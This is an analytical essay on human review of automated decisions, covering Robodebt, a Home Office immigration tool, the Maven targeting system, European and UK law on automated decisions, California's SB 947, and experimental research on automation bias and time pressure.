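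The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$720 million.

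The software calculated correctly, so the fault lay in the policy. A slower version of the policy would have been just as unlawful but would have reached far fewer people before the courts examined it. Officers who spoke to employers might also have seen how often the debts were false. Automation removed that check, and the promised savings gave those in charge a reason not to restore it.

### The Home Office's recommendations

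A system can favour agreement with its recommendations without setting any target. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends what officials should do next about people who may face removal from the country. Privacy International, a London charity, obtained its training manuals through freedom of information requests, and the *Guardian* reported on them in November 2024. Officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes for their reasons, but they could accept one by clicking a button, without explaining why.

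If accepting a recommendation takes 20 seconds and rejecting one takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 in a day spends an hour on them, while one who accepts the same 12 spends four minutes. A manager who compared the two officials by cases cleared would reward rubber-stamping, as in the example of the claims examiners. The manuals describe the difference in effort but do not show that managers scored officials this way.

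The Home Office said that the tool follows fixed rules rather than learning from data, that it makes work more efficient by setting priorities, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. Asking officials for reasons when they depart from a recommendation is also sensible, because the reasons can reveal faults in the tool or prejudice in the official. The Home Office could keep that benefit by asking for a short reason whether officials accept or reject a recommendation. The *Guardian*'s account did not give the tool's *override rate*, the share of recommendations that officials reject or change, so it cannot show whether the extra work of giving reasons led anyone to accept a bad recommendation.

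### Maven and the school in Minab

Speed does even more harm in war, where nobody can reverse a wrong decision. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, helps US forces find and choose what to attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

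The pace amounts to one target every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from it how long anyone spent on each. Fifty teams working side by side would each have had 72 minutes per target, and staff may have studied some sites for months beforehand. A high pace also doesn't prove that officers had a quota. Someone investigating the role of speed would need to know when staff last checked the information about the school, who approved the strike, and how long that person had to consider it.

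Press accounts that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and more than one of these could be true. If the intelligence was out of date, a slower process would have helped only if someone had used the time to check it. If people ignored a warning, the information was available and the failure was mainly theirs or their commanders'. If staff relied too much on AI, it matters whether the pace left them any alternative.

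Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether the pace, the software, the intelligence or the people involved caused the deaths at Minab.

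### What delay costs

Slow decisions also hurt people. A commander who waits too long may let an enemy launch a missile at a city. The harm is easier to count in health insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that federal inspectors found an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average. Patients may spend those days in hospital and have to pay part of the daily cost. A quick discharge can also be good for a patient. One former NaviHealth care coordinator supported using nH Predict because most people want to go home and face a lower risk of infection there.

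Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims, 600 of them from people who are entitled to the money. Working carefully, it takes three months and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the 600. Working fast, it takes one month and wrongly refuses 5 per cent. The fast method saves 570 people two months of waiting each, or 1,140 months in all, but wrongly refuses 18 more people. If the office corrects those mistakes within a year, the 18 people wait at most 216 months in all, and the fast method does much less harm overall. But if they never appeal and each loses ten years of benefits, the total loss is 2,160 months. The argument for speed therefore weakens as mistakes become harder to correct, and it is weakest in a case like Minab.

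An office can also speed up approvals without speeding up refusals. If software approves the clear cases at once, people have more time for the doubtful ones, though some claims will get through that a careful reviewer would have refused. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model for hospital and other inpatient admissions built to "Maximize Approvals". According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, CVS found that the model threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought should be refused. In 2022 CVS also set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often. The plan would have spared many patients the wait, but the company concluded that the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

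## What counts as human review

UnitedHealth, the Home Office and Anthropic's chief executive all answered critics by pointing to a person who makes the final decision or takes responsibility for it. At Cigna, a doctor also signed each refusal, after an average of 1.2 seconds. How reassuring this is depends on what the person does, and lawmakers in Europe and California have tried to define how much human involvement is enough.

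### Four roles

Suppose a benefits office uses software that scores claims for fraud. One official *decides* claims. She reads each file and treats the score as one piece of evidence, and nothing happens until she decides. A colleague *approves* refusals the software drafts, and they go out when he signs them. In another office, the software sends refusals automatically while someone *monitors* the totals and can halt the program. An appeals officer *reviews afterwards*, when a claimant complains.

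These people catch different mistakes. The monitor may notice that refusals doubled overnight, but will probably miss a single wrong one. The appeals officer can spend a morning on one file because few claimants appeal, but by then the claimant may have gone months without money. The approver sees every case before a mistake can do harm, but starts from an answer the system has already given. Only the approver and the appeals officer carry out human review; the monitor provides another kind of oversight. The official who decides isn't reviewing anything, because there is no automated decision yet.

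A throughput target can change an official's role from reviewing claims to signing drafts without changing her job title. If a file takes 12 minutes to read, an official working seven and a half hours a day can decide 37 claims. If her manager sets a daily target of 90 and signing a draft takes one minute, she can read about 33 files and must sign the other 57 unread, but the office will still record all 90 as decisions by an official.

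### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for an otherwise fully automated process that includes people only as a rubber stamp. His concern is mainly legal, because special rules often apply to purely automated decisions and an organisation can escape them by adding a person's signature. In testimony to Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca), he described people looking at a decision for three to five seconds so that someone could say a human had made it.

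One of Wagner's examples is airport security, where software uses booking records and social media data to pick out passengers whom police might search. Officers are free to ignore its suggestions, but Wagner thinks they rarely do, partly because police forces use the searches to check and adjust the system. He also cites an EU border agency figure that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller. This evidence is weak because the claim about officers rests on conversations with people who know the field, and the 12 seconds is an average over all travellers, so guards may spend much longer on those the software flags.

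His example of self-driving cars is better supported. Experiments found that drivers need around 10 seconds to regain basic control after the car has been driving itself, and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers nearly 280 metres in 10 seconds and about a kilometre in 35. A driver legally required to prevent a crash may therefore have no practical chance of doing so.

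That driver may still get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its nearest operator.

Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but designers had given them misleading instruments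 and managers had ignored filters that kept clogging.

The concept does not excuse every operator. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the company. Even if the driver deserved some blame, one can still ask why nobody else faced charges.

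Adding a nominal reviewer can leave a decision effectively automated while shifting the blame for it to the reviewer. For example, a warehouse supervisor who signs 40 dismissals drafted by software adds almost no judgment to them, but becomes the person to blame if one is unfair. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

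### Five conditions for real review

A person can review a decision properly only under certain conditions:

- *Competence*: the reviewer understands the work, what the software's output means and how it tends to go wrong.
- *Authority*: the reviewer can change the decision, and the organisation then acts on the change.
- *Information*: the reviewer has evidence that could show the output to be wrong, including the affected person's own account.
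- *Time*: the reviewer has long enough to examine that evidence.
- *Independence*: the reviewer gains nothing by agreeing with the software and risks nothing by disagreeing.

Most of these already appear somewhere in guidance or legislation. Wagner's testimony stresses time, training and support. Independence appears less often, but NaviHealth's practice shows why it belongs on the list. The company scored its case managers on how closely they kept to the program's predictions.

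An override rate of zero proves little about human review until somebody finds out how often the software is wrong. For example, a supervisor who can cancel automated warnings might let all 300 she sees in a year stand. If 5 per cent of such warnings are mistaken, the chance that all 300 were sound is about one in five million, so she has almost certainly missed some. If only one in a thousand is mistaken, the chance is 74 per cent, and a careful reviewer would be likely to have the same record. One way to estimate the error rate is to have an experienced manager from another site investigate 50 of the warnings from scratch.

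If that manager finds mistakes, the remedy depends on which condition was not met. The supervisor may have had only two minutes for each warning, or may never have seen the maintenance log. Or her own boss may once have asked her to justify a cancellation but never a warning. In that case she has formal authority but lacks independence, and more training would not help.

A reviewer who sees only the machine's own data may be unable to tell why a worker was slow. Suppose someone at head office receives the scan log of a picker who handled 600 items in eight hours. The reviewer can confirm that the rate was 75 an hour, and could catch an arithmetic error or scans credited to the wrong person. The log also shows an 80-minute gap, but the gap would look the same whether the conveyor broke or the picker took a nap.

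The machine's data is sometimes enough, though. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, mentions a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost a bonus. A reviewer with only a list of safety violations would have upheld the penalties, but one who watched the same system's footage could have seen the other car. The reviewer needs data that could reveal the mistake, whoever collected it. Asking the driver is often the easiest way to find out what to look for.

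All five conditions are necessary for good review, but a reviewer who meets them may still trust the machine too much. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

### "Solely automated" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

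Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement took a decision outside the article, quasi-automation would be enough to avoid it. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidelines in 2017, under which the involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines cover three of the five conditions, but they omit independence and do not expressly require time for the review.

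The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court disagreed because Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In the Ola case, the court also treated automated fraud scores and earnings profiles as falling under Article 22. The Uber ruling matters most because it requires a company that says people made a decision to show what those people did, which drivers cannot see for themselves.

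An organisation might also try to avoid Article 22 by having one company produce a score and another act on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the likelihood that people would repay, and that banks decided whether to lend. But a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that people would otherwise face a gap in their legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

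If courts extended this reasoning to employment, a vendor's productivity score could count as a decision when employers nearly always dismissed the people it ranked lowest. But the Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. A lender who follows a score in 97 of 100 cases may be rubber-stamping it, or may have checked every case and agreed with the score in those 97.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital laws, which the European Parliament and member states' governments were considering in 2026. The new wording would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle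 whether a decision with a token human reviewer counts as solely automated.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A decision that a person merely rubber-stamps therefore counts as automated. The Act permits most automated decisions, as long as the people affected can learn about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about it.

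Some scholars think this whole approach is mistaken. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, examines several reasons for such a right, including accuracy and dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He would keep the aim of protecting human agency but look for legal mechanisms other than a human in the loop. Green (2022) proposes that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The agency would have to make its case before anyone is harmed, but the process would be slow, and it is harder to imagine for a private warehouse than for a benefits office.

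### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

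Under the EU AI Act, high-risk uses include software that helps decide on promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits, or monitors their performance. But Article 14, which covers human oversight, does not generally require anyone to examine each decision. A firm might comply by appointing a well-trained monitor who never looks at any individual worker's case. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

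These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, because the technical standards were not ready.

The Act also covers only AI, which it defines as software that infers how to produce its outputs. It does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people. If a warehouse's program warns everyone who scans fewer than 90 items an hour, neither Article 14 nor the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies. For the same reason, the Act would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple. The EU's Platform Work Directive also covers rule-based programs, and it protects app companies' reviewers from dismissal for overriding the software.

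### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed four workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. One of them, California's Senate Bill 947, which its author calls the No Robo Bosses Act, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), mainly distinguishes between two degrees of reliance.

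An employer may not rely *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the employee if it cannot corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relies less heavily on the output does not have to corroborate the decision or the output.

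Reviewers have real authority if they can reject a figure as incomplete, and this could protect many people. The picker's rate of 75 an hour was accurate, but it didn't account for the broken conveyor. A reviewer who knew about the breakdown could call the rate incomplete, and the firm could not then use it to dismiss the picker.

The law requires much less information. The reviewer may corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or with other relevant material, such as personnel files, samples of work or interviews with witnesses. Because of that "or", the reviewer at head office who divided 600 by eight could claim to have complied. *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), on the blog SmarterArticles, makes a similar objection. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from CDF Labor Law, a law firm for employers, advises clients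 that a manager will need to look at evaluations, files and interviews. This is sensible, but the statute says only that supporting information "may include" them.

The wording is also unclear about what the reviewer has to corroborate. One clause refers to corroborating the decision, while the next clause and the required notice refer to corroborating the output. The scan log would corroborate the output by confirming that the picker handled 75 items an hour, but corroborating the decision would mean finding good grounds to dismiss the picker. Courts or the state's Labor Commissioner will probably have to settle which is required. The law sets no requirements for the reviewer's competence, time or independence.

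An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must give the employee a written notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a human corroborated the output, name a contact and explain that retaliation is illegal. The employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. Nobody has to tell employees about the system beforehand.

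The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and employees cannot sue under it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes four hours at $60 an hour, it costs the employer $240. If the penalty were the only risk, skipping the investigation would save money unless the state caught the employer nearly half the time. But courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies.

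The burden-of-proof rule helps employees more than the size of the penalty suggests. Once someone shows that an employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. As in the Uber case, the employer has to show what its people did, which will be hard if it keeps no record of its reviews.

### How the bill changed

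California's legislature had passed a broader bill in 2025, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed. It would have required employers to notify workers 30 days before first using a system and to describe any quota the system set or measured (LegiScan, *CA SB7*, 2025). It would also have banned using customer ratings as the main input for decisions. Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to harmless tools, and said that ratings could help employers reward good work. He also wanted to see first how well the state's new privacy rules worked. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach".

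Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, introduced SB 947 in February 2026. Legislators amended it eight times, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The early version described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) was much tougher than the final one.

| Version | Review required when the employer... | What the reviewer had to do | Could workers sue? |
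|---|---|---|---|
| SB 7, vetoed October 2025 | relies primarily on the output | review the output and any other relevant information | No |
| SB 947, March 2026 | uses the output to assist a decision | investigate independently and gather supporting information | Yes |
| SB 947, mid-June 2026 | relies primarily on the output | investigate independently | No |
| SB 947, enacted | relies primarily on the output | corroborate the decision, possibly from the system's own data | No |

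An independent investigation would have come closest to meeting the conditions on information and independence. Press releases from the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, changed along with the bill. In May, his office's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised "independent verification" of dismissals, but in August its *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) promised only "verification".

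SB 7 required the reviewer to look for other relevant information, which the enacted law, SB 947, makes optional. But SB 947 is stronger when the reviewer disagrees with the machine, because it forbids the employer to use the output. SB 7 did not say what should happen in that case.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which collects summaries of the bill's successive versions, shows two further cuts. Earlier versions covered "workers", including independent contractors, but the final law covers only employees. It also gives them a description of their data instead of a copy of the last 12 months' data, as earlier versions did.

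### The case against the law and the case for it

Employers argued successfully for several of these changes. A coalition including the Chamber of Commerce told the Senate committee that requiring an investigation whenever software "assists" would treat a tool that informed 1 per cent of a decision like one that informed 99 per cent. It also feared that workers would obtain confidential evidence from workplace investigations, such as what colleagues had said about them. Cities and counties said that nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing such systems, and that their union contracts already let staff appeal. These are reasonable points about scope. The coalition's broader warning, that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias, is harder to assess because the coalition gave no figures.

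The most detailed criticism of the near-final bill came from the software industry. Business Software Alliance (2026) objected that "primarily" was undefined. A manager who weights a productivity score at 40 per cent, and attendance and a supervisor's opinion at 30 per cent each, could be unsure whether the duty applies. The rule on proof gives such a manager a reason to corroborate the score anyway.

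The Alliance also argued that California had already dealt with the problem. Under the state's privacy rules, which businesses must follow for significant decisions from 1 January 2027, a decision involves a human only if the reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Otherwise the rules treat the decision as automated, and the business must give notice in advance and generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. The privacy agency had considered covering systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but chose the narrower rule despite critics' warnings that employers would keep reviewers in name only.

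The Alliance is right that employers will face overlapping definitions, but its description of the privacy rules also shows a weakness in SB 947. The privacy rules require the reviewer to consider other information as well as the system's output, while SB 947 lets the reviewer rely on the system's own data. A reviewer who only rechecks the scan log may therefore satisfy SB 947 without meeting the older privacy rules. Since SB 947 leaves those rules in force, large employers may have to meet the stricter test to avoid the duties that come with automation.

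Unions argued that some employers no longer involved people in decisions about workers. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement quotes their evidence, a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing site. The survey found that 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and that a fifth of those, or 12 per cent of all managers, let it make final decisions without human input. A commercial survey of this kind is weak evidence. The unions also cited Amazon Flex, a delivery app that can penalise drivers for traffic jams and locked gates. The final law will not protect many of these drivers if they count as independent contractors.

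After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) called the four laws the first of their kind in the country and said they would "ensure human control over this technology". That overstates what SB 947 does. An employer will have to involve a person before dismissing a worker based on a score, and that person's doubts will have legal force. But the law does not require the employer to give the person enough time to assess the case.

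The bill may not cover the best-known case of this kind. The Senate committee retells the case of a Mr Diallo, whose manager had been laid off and had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The system cancelled his entry pass, then locked him out of his accounts, and security guards escorted him from the building. His new manager could do nothing, and the company took three weeks to find the cause. The committee writes that the bill is meant to address precisely this situation. But the bill covers only employees, and Diallo worked under a contract, so it might not cover him. The system also acted on an expired date rather than scoring or classifying him, so it may not count as an automated decision system under the bill's definition.

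## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

A reviewer can have the competence, authority, information and independence to overrule a machine and still lack the time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the time requirement as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

If properly reviewing all the cases that need it each day would take more time than the reviewers have between them, some cases will go without proper review, whatever the rules require.

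Suppose software at a benefits office drafts 600 decisions a day, and a proper review takes 12 minutes. Reviewing them all properly would take 7,200 minutes, or 20 reviewers working 360 minutes each. If the office has only five reviewers, they have 1,800 minutes between them. They can review 150 cases properly and sign the other 450 unread, or they can spend three minutes on each case.

Reviewers can spend 12 minutes on each of 150 drafts a day or three minutes on each of all 600. Which catches more mistakes depends on whether reviewers can tell which files are doubtful and how long the mistakes take to find. If 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong, there are 30 bad ones a day. Suppose a 12-minute review catches 80 per cent of the bad drafts it covers. Reviewers who pick their 150 files at random will see seven or eight bad drafts on average and catch six. If they can spot doubtful files well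 enough to include half of the bad drafts, they will catch 12. Three-minute reviews of all 600 would also catch 12 if they found 40 per cent of the bad drafts. That is plausible if most of the mistakes are wrong dates, but not if finding them means reading the medical evidence.

Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its terms are hard to measure precisely because tired reviewers need longer and people disagree about what a proper review includes. But an office can roughly estimate *L* by timing a few careful reviewers who have no target to meet, and a rough estimate is enough to reveal a shortage of four to one.

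### What officials do with less time

The most thorough evidence comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 had 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 had 23.4. Supervisors generally assigned applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners got much the same work and less time to do it. Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, so their results don't simply reflect the office promoting lenient people.

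As patent examiners' time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Overall, the office granted 68 per cent of applications. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and less often objected that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare. Owners renewed the extra patents less often and later patents cited them less, which suggests they were weaker.

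Promotion also reduced supervision. Senior colleagues check junior examiners' work, but the last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, which might have made them more lenient regardless of how much time they had. However, grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which cut examiners' time without loosening the checks. In one model, grant rates rose 19 points in total, 13.5 of them before examiners could sign off any decisions alone. In another that also accounted for years of experience, they rose 10.8 points, 5 of them before that stage. Time pressure therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

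Frakes and Wasserman can't show directly that the extra patents were invalid. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), a critic attacked their later work for starting from a "bad patents" premise that the critic said had harmed the patent system, but called their conclusions about giving examiners more time "seemingly innocuous". This dispute is about how many patents there should be and doesn't undermine the link between time and scrutiny.

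Hurried patent examiners leaned towards granting because refusing takes more work. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who can't set out a reason to refuse must grant it. If software drafts refusals and a reviewer has to justify disagreeing, the same shortage of time would probably produce more refusals.

Appeal judges show a similar pattern, and their job is closer to reviewing a machine because they start from a decision someone else has made. From 2002, a surge of cases from one federal agency raised the caseloads of two US appeals courts by more than 40 per cent and barely affected the others. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found that the two busy courts began to overrule lower courts less often in civil appeals, which were unrelated to the surge.

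The opposite change happened in Israel in 2012, when two of the country's six magistrate's court districts gained six senior registrars to hold evening hearings. This cut each civil judge's caseload there by about 14 per cent. The authorities chose the two districts for the location of their buildings, so the change was close to a random experiment. *Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) compared 2,085 small claims from before and after. Judges with fewer cases heard witnesses more often, wrote fewer summary judgments and explained their decisions at greater length, rather than taking more leisure as some economists had predicted. Plaintiffs became at least 18 per cent more likely to win in full. These results don't show how many of the extra wins were deserved, but the judges reached them after looking at more evidence.

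Some agencies set such workloads as explicit targets. The US Social Security Administration expects each of its disability judges to decide at least 500 cases a year, according to *Social Security Disability*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In a working year of 1,840 hours, that leaves about three hours and 40 minutes per case, including the file, hearing and decision. The judges' association sued the agency. In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, a federal appeals court accepted that beyond some point a higher quota makes people spend less time on each task, and compared the judges to workers boning chickens on a faster conveyor belt. But the court saw this as a loss of quality rather than an attack on the judges' independence.

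### Why people follow a wrong machine

None of these officials had a machine's answer in front of them. Reviewers who see one may also show automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, for instance by refusing an honest claim because a fraud program flagged it, even though the payslips in the file support the claim. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the program raised no alarm, for instance by paying a forged claim.

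*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier research from settings such as aviation. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. It also describes *complacency*, a lapse in monitoring that appears when an automated task competes with other tasks for a person's attention, as it would for a reviewer who has a queue of 600 cases and a phone that keeps ringing. Practice alone does not overcome complacency.

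Good software can make the problem worse. If a program is wrong once in 100 cases, a reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each will work for 20 hours to find one mistake. Skipping the check is nearly always harmless, so the reviewer learns to keep skipping it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite earlier research in which people made this kind of error more often with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

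Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested whether people can tell when to trust an algorithm. They asked 1,156 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 others to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 real cases, and most saw an algorithm's estimate. Seeing the estimate generally improved their accuracy, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. They could not judge how accurate the algorithm was or how accurate they were. In nearly every version of the test, they relied on the algorithm no more when it did well than when it did badly.

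When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people usually did, participants who saw the plain estimate moved their own estimates halfway towards it if the defendant was black, but only about an eighth of the way if the defendant was white. The participants were ordinary people paid a few dollars, and real judges may behave differently. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode recommendations for release that were based on risk scores, and relied on the scores less over time. This rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment is called *algorithm aversion*, and it can be as harmful as excessive trust when the machine is right.

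Experience helps reviewers catch a machine's errors, but even very experienced reviewers often miss them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

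### Experiments with current systems

Chatbots can produce arguments for their answers, which older programs could not. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered puzzles about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. Some participants got a model whose arguments had always supported the right answer, and others got one whose arguments had always supported the wrong answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent.

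The puzzles were deliberately hard. Each had two possible answers, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 per cent right, about what they would have got by guessing. A reviewer with a case file has more evidence to work with. But reviewers at a benefits office are like the participants who got no feedback, because they don't learn which refusals were wrong unless the claimant appeals.

The kind of feedback also matters. In Green and Chen's experiment, telling people how each case had turned out made their predictions worse. A defendant with a 40 per cent risk of missing court either misses it or doesn't, and participants who saw these results began to guess 0 or 100 per cent. The puzzles had definite answers, so a model's mistakes were plain. A wrongly calculated benefit is similar, but predicting that someone will commit fraud is more like predicting whether a defendant will miss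 court. For predictions, reviewers would need to see results for hundreds of similar cases together.

Other recent results are less gloomy. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target-identification task. The cadets answered alone, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 comparable members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though the public sample took the test earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, which is very different from working in a command post under fire. And because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment did not test reviewers who see the machine's answer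 first.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects experts' use of AI advice. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. The wrong switches were about 7 per cent of all assessments. That share was about the same with and without time pressure, but pressure seems to have made the errors larger.

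This is evidence against a simple rule that people defer more often when rushed. The figures are only descriptive, however, and 7 per cent understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 assessments include all those in which it was right. If, for example, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold in 100 cases where the expert started on the right side, experts would have given way in 38 per cent of them.

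People working with machines have also done better than people working alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, though they took longer. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

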